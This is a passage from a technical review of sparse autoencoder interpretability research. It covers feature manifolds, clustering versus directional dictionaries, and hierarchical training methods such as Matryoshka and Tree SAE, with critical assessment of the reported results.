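m · (1/m)³/12 = 1/(12m²).

A single cluster leaves an error of 1/12, so m clusters leave 1/m² of the variance unexplained. Suppose instead that the points form four narrow groups, each 0.1 wide, centred at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the unexplained variance in both cases.

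| Clusters | Even spread | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Adding a fourth cluster removes 44% of the remaining error for the evenly spread data, but more than 99% for the grouped data. After that, both errors fall at a similar rate, because each narrow group is a short continuum.

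The error falls more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions. The number of clusters of width r needed to cover a D-dimensional surface is proportional to 1/r^D. With m clusters, the width therefore shrinks as m^(−1/D), and the squared error as m^(−2/D). *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) gives this rate for the best possible centroids. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many clusters on a curve, twice as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 32 times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

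K-means error on real activations declines slowly in this way. In layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues measured an average squared error of 1.53 with 1,000 clusters, 1.27 with 8,000 and 1.10 with 32,000. If the activations formed a single smooth surface, these figures would imply that it had about 20 to 22 dimensions. The same calculation gives 24 to 30 dimensions for later layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

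But a smooth decline is weak evidence for a continuum. Thousands of separate groups, some common and some rare, would each cause a drop at a different number of clusters, and the drops could add up to a smooth curve. The test is more informative when run on one family of latents at a time, such as those that replaced a single broad latent.

### Why an autoencoder would cut up a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve without cutting it into pieces, because it can add latents together in different amounts. For example, four latents that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. K-means has to cut the curve into pieces because it reconstructs every point in a cluster as the same centroid.

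The L1 penalty nevertheless favours more latents. With n evenly spaced decoder directions, every point on a circle of radius one is a sum of the two directions on either side of it. The average L1 penalty for an exact reconstruction is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n).

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can't go below 1, and the excess over 1 shrinks roughly as 1/n² for n latents, the same rate as the k-means error on a curve.

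In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, an example of a manifold (here, a smooth curve or surface). The larger dictionaries "tiled" the circle with latents that each fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

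The tiling disappeared when the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because ReLU latents have flat boundaries. A flat boundary that cuts a short arc off one circle cuts a wider arc off a larger circle and may miss a smaller one entirely, so a latent can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every distance. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, and call this result arguably their most important observation.

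A strict limit on the number of active latents can force splitting even without an L1 penalty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that accurate reconstruction requires splitting any feature that has more dimensions than the number of latents that may fire together. For example, if the data fill a disc and only one latent may fire, every reconstruction lies along one of the decoder directions, so reducing the error requires more directions.

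### What tiling would cost

If common manifolds can absorb many latents, fewer remain for rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …,

where Lᵢ gives the loss on feature i for each number of latents. A discrete feature, which is either present at a fixed strength or absent, needs only one latent, and a second doesn't help. The best dictionary for discrete features therefore has one latent for each of the N most common ones. If the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss approaches its minimum as N^(−α). This is a smooth curve even though the data contain no continuum at all.

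If the features are instead manifolds whose loss falls as n^(−β), the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. When β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large captures only about 25 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured just 3 million features.

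Neither exponent is known for real networks. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, but β is effectively infinite if a feature's strength varies, because the loss soon stops improving. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. This estimate is doubtful because the slopes they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their formula.

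Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for tiling, in which many latents cover one low-dimensional manifold. Neighbouring latents would then have nearly identical decoder directions, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had such close neighbours. In the dictionary they examined more closely, whenever a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour never fired in over 250 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on an image model had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries waste latents on tiling manifolds.

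### Do sibling latents fire together?

Another proposed test measures how often the latents that replace a broad one fire together. Suppose a latent for colour splits into three. If the three fire together in varying proportions, as red, green and blue light mix on a screen, they are axes of a shared space. If they rarely fire together, they look like alternatives, and the broad latent is their common category.

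Days of the week show why the second result is hard to interpret. A text usually refers to one day at a time, so latents for single days should rarely fire together. Yet the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. Treating the latents as seven separate groups would leave out this order, even if they rarely fire together.

Latents that cover stretches of a real continuum can also look like alternatives. When 24 latents tile a circle, as in the calculation above, only neighbours fire together, which is 24 of the 276 possible pairs. A low average rate of firing together therefore rules out axes that mix freely, but it can't distinguish separate groups from short stretches of a curve. To distinguish them, one would have to check whether the pairs that fire together form a chain, and whether activations occur all along it or leave gaps between the latents.

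Latents can divide a group in ways that have no recognisable meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied sentences with two names, which can appear in only two orders. The autoencoders split name order into ten or more latents. These fired on small, mostly separate sets of examples with the same order, and the sets had no clear meaning. Autoencoders trained from different random starts or on different data learned latents that were more alike than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting.

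Levinson (2026) proposes a stricter test for mixtures in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A mixture passes if its proportions predict the model's behavior better than any single latent does. Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary by their decoder directions and looked for groups whose combined contributions filled a triangle or tetrahedron. Each activation then has coordinates for how close it is to each corner. Levinson compared how well these coordinates and the best single latent predicted the log-probability of each of 50 possible next tokens.

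Five of the 13 candidate groups passed the test in at least one region. Three passed near the corners and four in the interior, with two passing in both. Levinson's results list no passes among three groups of randomly chosen latents, but a caption in the paper says one passed. The comparison also somewhat favours the coordinates, since it sets several numbers against one. Comparing them with all the latents in the group would be fairer.

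One of the five groups has six latents, and its corners seem to correspond to first, second and third person. The group passed the test near its corners but failed in the interior, where a real mixture should be most useful for prediction. Its latents may therefore be closer to alternatives than to parts of a mixture. Eight of the 13 groups failed both versions of the test, so latents that appear to span a shared space often don't act as a mixture.

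### Curved structures in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. A feature with a single direction is then the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

| Regime | Latents for the manifold | Latents that fire at one point | How pairs behave |
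|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one per dimension | All of them | Fire together |
| Shattering | Many more | One or very few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more | An overlapping subset that changes along the manifold | Some of each |

To measure how pairs behave, they set sᵢ to 1 when latent i fires and −1 when it doesn't, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. The probability of a firing pattern is proportional to

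exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more than this and the other latents would predict, and negative if they fire together less. Averaging the signs of J over a group gives a value near +1 for capture, near −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution. A set of truly separate groups would also score near −1, so this more careful version of the co-activation test has the same blind spot.

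Bhalla and colleagues found all three regimes in artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and doughnuts, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, varying the number that could fire on each activation from 3 to 25. The autoencoders shattered the manifolds when few latents could fire, captured them at intermediate numbers, and diluted them when many could fire. The same manifold can therefore produce latents that look like clusters or like axes, depending on the sparsity setting.

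For real data, they used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Temperatures and ages formed lines, days a circle, and years a helix. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. All of them needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions, which the researchers classify as dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, gives the example of temperature, where one latent, labelled as cold weather and its effects, fires at one end of the line and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other.

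Some of these latents don't cover a single stretch. Most of the autoencoders trained on years had latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. A year is then a combination of a decade and a digit, which is closer to the colour-and-shape example than to a curve cut into pieces.

The boundaries between latents seem somewhat arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' values on points from one manifold matched well. We would expect this if each autoencoder divided the same curve in different places. However, the result is only modest support for a continuum, because any two autoencoders that reconstruct the points accurately must preserve their positions.

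The prompts also limit what the study can show. If sentences differ only in one number, a smooth network is likely to place their activations along some kind of curve. The results establish that Llama contains continua and that autoencoders split them, but they don't establish how many of the splits in an ordinary dictionary arise this way.

The study also suggests that grouping latents by decoder direction can miss related ones, though the test was small, with only nine latents. The researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of three topics (colours, days and temperature) and tested whether five measures of similarity could recover the three sets. Measures based on latents firing together worked best, and the cosine similarity of decoder directions failed. Latents that act as axes of a shared space can be at right angles to each other, so their directions may not form a cluster.

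The difference between regions and directions is also larger for continua. On an evenly filled interval, 10 clusters explain 99% of the variance. If an activation is the sum of points from two such intervals, independent and at right angles, a partition needs about 100 clusters for the same accuracy, and with three intervals it needs about 1,000. A dictionary that covers each interval separately and adds the results needs 20 entries for two intervals and 30 for three. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries whose entries are points and whose reconstructions are weighted averages of those points. When activations are sums of points from two manifolds, each entry describes one particular combination, so no subset of entries can isolate either manifold.

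### Is there a real difference?

One objection is that "discrete but very similar" and "continuous but cut into pieces" are not distinct hypotheses. All features are discrete because a computer stores activations with finite precision, but they are also all approximately continuous because a tiny change to an activation hardly changes what the network does.

The four groups on the line suggest a partial answer, since those points are discrete at the scale of the gaps between groups and continuous at the scale of a single group. Whether a family of latents marks groups or stretches therefore depends on the scale, and the answer at a given scale can be tested. If there are groups, the error should drop sharply at some dictionary size, few activations should lie between the latents, and separately trained dictionaries should put the boundaries in the same places. Activations may also be denser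 in some places but never absent, and in these intermediate cases the objection is right that neither description is better.

Changing the activations may offer another test, because points between two separate groups should rarely produce sensible predictions. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along their manifolds, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. This is weak evidence of a continuum, because a network's output changes smoothly along any path, including one between two unrelated groups. The path also passed through the average activation for each range of values, so words for intermediate temperatures should appear in the right order whether or not the activations form a continuum. A better test would compare a straight line from cold to hot with a curved path of the same length, to see which gives sensible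 predictions throughout.

### Regions with directions inside them

A mixture of factor analysers does not require a choice between groups and continua. It describes an activation as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z.

Here k is the number of a region, μ_k is its centroid, and the columns of W_k are directions that belong to that region. The vector z specifies how far the activation lies along each direction. The full model adds a small amount of random noise. If W_k z were always zero, only the centroids would remain, as in k-means. With a single region, the model would describe all activations using the same few directions. The model assigns each activation to the region that makes it most probable, so a long, thin region can include points that are closer to another centroid. Only the space spanned by the columns of W_k is meaningful, not the individual columns, because rotating them gives an equivalent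 model.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They trained each one on 100 million activations.

Some regions were narrow and covered one word in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme. One narrow region in Llama covered the word "National", and its directions separated historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. A broad region covered film and fiction genres, with directions for fantasy, television and detective stories. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, as in feature splitting, and this effect was stronger in Gemma than in Llama.

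Broad concepts often extended over several regions. For example, one group of neighbouring regions covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. In a sample of 670 from the models with 8,000 regions, a language model classified 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three. It is hard to tell how strong this pattern is without a figure for randomly chosen regions.

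In layer 6 of Gemma, 1,000 regions with ten directions each had a reconstruction error of 1.098, compared with 1.104 for 32,000 k-means clusters. In the later layers of both models, 1,000 regions also had lower error than 32,000 clusters. Letting activations vary within each region can therefore achieve most of the error reduction that k-means gets from splitting 1,000 clusters into 32,000. This fits a continuum but doesn't prove one, since ten directions can also fit the centres of eleven separate subgroups exactly.

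Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders had lower error than mixture models in every setting, but their figures include exceptions. In layer 8 of Llama, all three mixture models had much lower error than the autoencoder, and in layer 18 of Gemma, the largest had slightly lower error. Bhalla and colleagues found a wider gap in favor of autoencoders. Their mixture model explained only about 55% of the variance in Llama, while most of their autoencoders explained about 85% or more.

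Localisation tests measure whether a method can find and change one property inside the model without disturbing others. The table shows accuracy on facts about places and on the position of the answer in multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the best supervised method, which uses labelled examples to learn where each property is.

| Model and property | Autoencoder | Mixture | Supervised |
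|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The mixtures beat the autoencoders on every property. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures with only 25 to 250 regions for these tests, using the benchmark's own examples, so part of the advantage may come from the training data.

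Centroids alone are enough for facts about places but not for answer position. The same is true of a single region with directions only, which matched the full mixture on places but reached only 35% accuracy on answer position in Gemma. Success on facts about places is therefore not evidence for regions over directions, while answer position needed both regions and directions.

The last comparison was steering, which means changing activations to make the model write about a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues steered with the mixtures by moving the activation part of the way to a centroid, and with the autoencoders by adding a multiple of a decoder direction. Another language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The centroids' median score was about twice the autoencoders' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the centroids did worse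 in Llama's layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

However, each method steered towards its own concepts, using 250 randomly chosen centroids or latents and their descriptions. A centroid for a common word or broad theme may be an easier target than a narrow latent. Moving towards a centroid also overwrites other properties, as in the Qwen experiment, so the higher scores don't show that steering towards a centroid changes only one property.

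## Can a dictionary be trained to keep the hierarchy?

As a dictionary grows, its broad latents can disappear, or absorption can stop them from firing on some of the text they should cover. Since 2025, several groups have changed the training objective so that a single model keeps both broad and narrow latents. In some designs, a parent and its child fire together and the model adds their contributions. In others, the children replace the parent, as smaller clusters can replace a larger one.

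### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design takes its name from Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and chose several cut-off points. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation on their own. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. If

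x̂_m = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + … + f_m(x)d_m

is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where the sum runs over the five values of m. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing, and a BatchTopK rule sets the average number of active latents.

The toy model with parent direction p and child direction c shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation is p + c, the parent latent is in the first group, and the child latent is in a later one. If both latents fire, the full dictionary makes no error, and the first group leaves out only c, for a squared error of 1. If the child latent has absorbed the parent's direction and fires alone, the full dictionary still makes no error, but the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption removes one active latent without increasing the error,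 but here it also raises the first group's error from 1 to 2.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues also predict that once the first group contains the parent latent, firing a child latent lowers the loss whenever the squared length of the child's own part exceeds the penalty for one active latent. This holds however many of the child's siblings are present.

Each level of a Matryoshka autoencoder keeps all the latents from the previous level and adds new ones, whereas each level of a cluster tree replaces the groups above it.

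Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, in which a child never occurred without its parent. Parent latents in an ordinary autoencoder stopped firing when a child was present, while those in the Matryoshka version kept firing, and its decoder directions nearly matched the true ones. The paper lists a controller that steered L0 towards its true average of 1.23 only for the Matryoshka version, so the comparison may not have been quite equal.

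The next experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had latents for the two names, but its latent for female words still fired on both.

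On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It usually needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary autoencoder needed about three. It explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its latents also had less in common with each other. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done, and it explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for an ordinary autoencoder.

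Most of the latents that fire are broad ones. In a Matryoshka dictionary of 36,864 latents, an average activation used 22 of the first 2,304 and 10 of the rest. Even if each of those 10 refined a different broad latent, 12 broad latents would still fire without a narrower latent refining them.

Sorting an ordinary dictionary by importance is not enough to match the reconstruction quality of nested training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) ranked the latents of ordinary autoencoders by their average squared value and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Matryoshka dictionaries gave better reconstructions at every size, but the latents of the pruned ordinary dictionaries were easier to interpret.

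### A centroid and a correction

A parent latent that has to reconstruct the input alone may not learn p exactly. If the first level has only one latent for a family of four equally common children, the nested loss favours the family's centroid, as in the earlier example of children that share a latent. The centroid leaves an error of 0.75, compared with 1 for p.

A child latent in a later group then has to supply what the centroid lacks, which for the first child is

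c₁ − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)/4.

This is a two-level clustering written as a sum. The first term gives the centre of the large cluster, and the second gives the step from there to the centre of the small one. If the parent often occurs alone, the best direction for its latent moves back towards p. Most parents occurred alone in Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, which may be why the learned directions were so close to the true ones.

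The loss does not specify which narrow latent belongs under which broad one. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees by linking latents from dictionaries of different sizes, using a version of masked cosine similarity. Some latents had several parents, and the researchers kept only the strongest link for each to simplify the drawing.

### Parents that equal the sum of their children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as evidence that the model's own concepts form a hierarchy, and try to record that hierarchy. Their Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder trains four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each dictionary independently reconstructs the whole activation, using about 50 active latents. A latent can have one parent, in the next smaller dictionary.

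For a parent i, the objective adds the term

ρ ‖fᵢ(x)dᵢ − Σ fⱼ(x)dⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the parent's children and ρ is 0.01. This term is zero when the children together contribute exactly what the parent does. The rest of the objective is the usual squared error and sparsity penalty for each dictionary. During training, the method also replaces a random 5% of the parents' contributions with those of their children, so the two have to be interchangeable.

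The links are updated every 5,000 training steps. Each latent's parent becomes the latent in the smaller dictionary whose encoder row is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

Of these designs, this one is closest to a cluster tree. A parent and its child should fire on the same activation, but they belong to separate reconstructions and are never added together. If the extra term were zero and only one child fired at a time, every split would be perfect by Suvorikova and colleagues' definition.

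Luo and colleagues compared the method with dictionaries that they trained separately and then linked by the same rule. The last column counts mismatches, where a parent fires but none of its children do, or at least one child fires but the parent doesn't.

| Model | Training | Parent fires, given child | Child fires, given parent | Mismatches per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Together | 77% | 43% | 21.3 |
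| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Separate | 66% | 34% | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | Together | 35% | 20% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | Separate | 31% | 18% | 46.4 |

Training the levels together improved every figure, but the latents are still far from forming a tree. When a child fires, its parent is off almost a quarter of the time in Gemma and nearly two thirds of the time in Qwen. Gemma also has about 21 mismatches per activation, with only about 50 latents firing at each level.

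Some of the agreement may come from parents with only one child, which have not split. Each dictionary is twice the size of the one before, and a fifth of its latents have no parent, so latents in the smaller dictionary have only 1.6 children on average. Many parents must therefore have just one child, and the extra term trains each of these parents and its child to be copies of each other. Luo and colleagues do not report the agreement separately for parents with several children.

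Some of the trees make sense. A latent for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines, which has one child for words containing "science" and another for names such as "biology" and "physics". Absorption also fell in the largest dictionary, from about 16% to 8%, although Luo and colleagues had not designed the method to reduce it. Explained variance hardly changed (71.0% compared with 71.2%).

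A language model also judged 5,000 pairs of linked latents, and found a parent-child relation more often than it did for pairs from the separately trained dictionaries. The researchers didn't mix in unrelated pairs, which would have shown how often the model reports a relation where there is none.

### Why firing together is not enough

Researchers usually look for parents and children in a finished dictionary by checking coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. Unrelated latents can pass this test. In the earlier example from *Tree SAE*, the parent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", and the child mainly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent with no clear meaning that fires on about 20% of all tokens also passes as the parent of many narrow ones.

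The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a linear probe to detect when the child fires and takes the probe's direction, v, as the direction of the child's concept. With all vectors scaled to length one, the score of a pair is

min(v · d_child, v · d_parent).

A high score means both decoder directions contribute to the concept. In the toy model, if v is (p + c)/√2 and the two latents have directions p and c, each product is about 0.71, and so is the score. If the parent's direction were orthogonal to v, the score would be zero regardless of the parent's coverage.

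Neither test works alone. If the child has absorbed the parent, its decoder direction is (p + c)/√2 and the score is still 0.71. Only the coverage test detects this, because the parent is then off when the child fires. The paper also describes a latent for "Monday" whose probe is closer to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the latent for time, so the prefix latent would look like the better parent if only directions were compared.

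The paper's own design, also called Tree SAE, builds both conditions into training. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and gives each latent one parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A gate sets a child's value to zero unless its parent fires, so coverage is always complete. The design uses the nested loss from Matryoshka autoencoders, with one reconstruction for each layer, so the child's contribution adds to its parent's.

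The main test used dictionaries of about 24,600 latents on GPT-2 Small. For 100 parents from each dictionary, a parent-child pair passed if both latents were among the five most similar to the child's probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAE than in Matryoshka, TopK or matching-pursuit autoencoders, although the paper shows the size of the gain only in charts. Tree SAE also explained more variance than Matryoshka and TopK, and its absorption was about as low as Matryoshka's. Its main drawback was that it had more dead latents.

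This test favours Tree SAE, because its gate and nested loss push a pair towards the reconstruction condition, at least in the simple case for which the paper proves it. The built-in links did only slightly better than links found by a coverage search in the same dictionary, so most of the gain must come from the latents that this training produces, and little from having the tree built in.

Children of the same parent are close to being alternatives, since they fired together less than 3% of the time, though the paper doesn't give the rate for unrelated latents, which may also be low. They are further from covering all the cases in which their parents fire. In the sparsest two-layer version, 26 latents fire in the first layer and six in the second, so at least 20 of the 26 have no active child. The children therefore represent special cases, and much of the parents' firing is not divided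 among them.

### A penalty that spans many activations

An ordinary sparsity penalty looks at one activation at a time, so it can't tell whether a feature uses the same latent from one activation to the next. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that can. For a batch of activations, let

Nᵢ = √(Σ fᵢ(x)²),

where the sum runs over the whole batch. For each latent i, the method finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction. It then penalises r²(Nᵢ + Nⱼ), averaged over all latents, where r is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

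Suppose a feature occurs at strength 1 on four activations. If one latent covers all four, N is 2. If two latents cover two activations each, their N values sum to √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 either way, so only the new penalty discourages the split.

It can reverse the preference for absorption too. Suppose that, out of 100 activations, 80 contain a parent alone and 20 contain the parent and a child, all at strength 1:

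| Latents | Total L1 penalty | Sum of the two N values |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child separate | 120 | 14.5 |
| Child has absorbed parent | 108.3 | 15.3 |

In this example, the sum of N values favours separate latents as long as the parent occurs more often without the child than with it. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition under which the penalty discourages absorption, and it held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

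The dictionaries compared were trained on Gemma-2-2B and had 65,536 latents, with an average of 100 active. Each run was repeated with five random starting points. One of the methods, OrtSAE, adds a penalty for similar decoder directions that doesn't depend on how the latents fire.

| Autoencoder | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 |
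| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption and preserved the language model's output slightly better than the Matryoshka version, which had the least absorption. But OrtSAE did nearly as well as C²R, and their margins of error overlap. Because of the factor r², C²R also pushes decoder directions apart, so most of its benefit may come from that rather than from consistency across activations.

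C²R encourages a parent and child feature to keep separate directions and fire together, but it has no levels or links to record that they are related. Jin and colleagues also warn that it may suppress real distinctions between features with fairly similar directions.

### Could training create the tree?

The absorption results are the most reliable because researchers know in advance which words start with S, and none of these objectives involves spelling. When a latent for S still fires on "short", the method has preserved a broad latent that an ordinary dictionary would have damaged.

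A tree of links between latents is weaker evidence of hierarchy, because two of the designs always produce one, as repeated k-means does. The Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder allows each latent at most one parent, and Tree SAE lets a child latent fire only when its parent fires.

Luo and colleagues compared several kinds of tree. Mismatches rose from 21.3 to 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent, to 24.2 when the links stayed as they were early in training, and to 22.8 when no parent could have more than two children. These comparisons help to choose between trees, but they don't test a tree against a structure in which a latent can have two parents. Leaving out the fifth of latents with the weakest matches improves the agreement, but that could happen with any data.

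Even sensible links may be a product of training. When Tree SAE moves a dead latent to a new parent, it favours parents with a large accumulated error, regardless of meaning. Training then adapts the latent to the text that activates its new parent. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, a latent could learn blue squares whether it was placed under "blue" or "square". Either link would look right to a human or a language model, but neither would show that the data form a tree.

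With artificial data, a dictionary's latents can be compared with known features. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a set of 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees with mutually exclusive siblings. Of the 4,096-latent dictionaries they trained on it, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, although their explained variance was poor. This is good evidence that nested training helps recover an existing hierarchy, and it comes from a much larger set of features than the 20 used by Bussmann and colleagues.

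Methods that succeed on small artificial trees don't always work as well on language models. Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. According to *Tree SAE*, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) showed that these autoencoders recover an artificial hierarchy that Matryoshka autoencoders only partly reconstruct. On GPT-2 Small, however, matching-pursuit autoencoders had more absorption than ordinary TopK autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit improves reconstruction by fitting the interference between features without learning the features themselves.

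The opposite test would check whether a method still produces convincing parents and children when the data has no hierarchy. The *SynthSAEBench* toolkit could supply such data, since it lets users change any part of the artificial data. None of the papers on Matryoshka autoencoders, the Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder, Tree SAE or C²R reports this test. They don't report training with shuffled links either, which would show how much agreement the constraint produces by itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does use deliberately broken autoencoders, with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, to check evaluation scores.

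Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind in *HiPACE*, on ordinary TopK dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160m. They took families of nouns, such as fruits, from the lexical database WordNet and measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent concept than the children. Their theory predicts how this gap should vary between families, and it expects a negative correlation with the prediction. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. They then replaced the children with words from other families, and none of 500 random versions gave as strong a result. A different measure at layer 11 failed this check because random families often gave equally strong results.

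Repeating the training would be another useful test. If a hierarchy reflects the language model's own structure, separate runs should produce roughly the same parents for the same children. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across runs. Jin and colleagues found stable absorption scores across five runs but didn't compare the latents themselves. Neither Luo and colleagues nor *Tree SAE* reports whether a second run produces the same tree.
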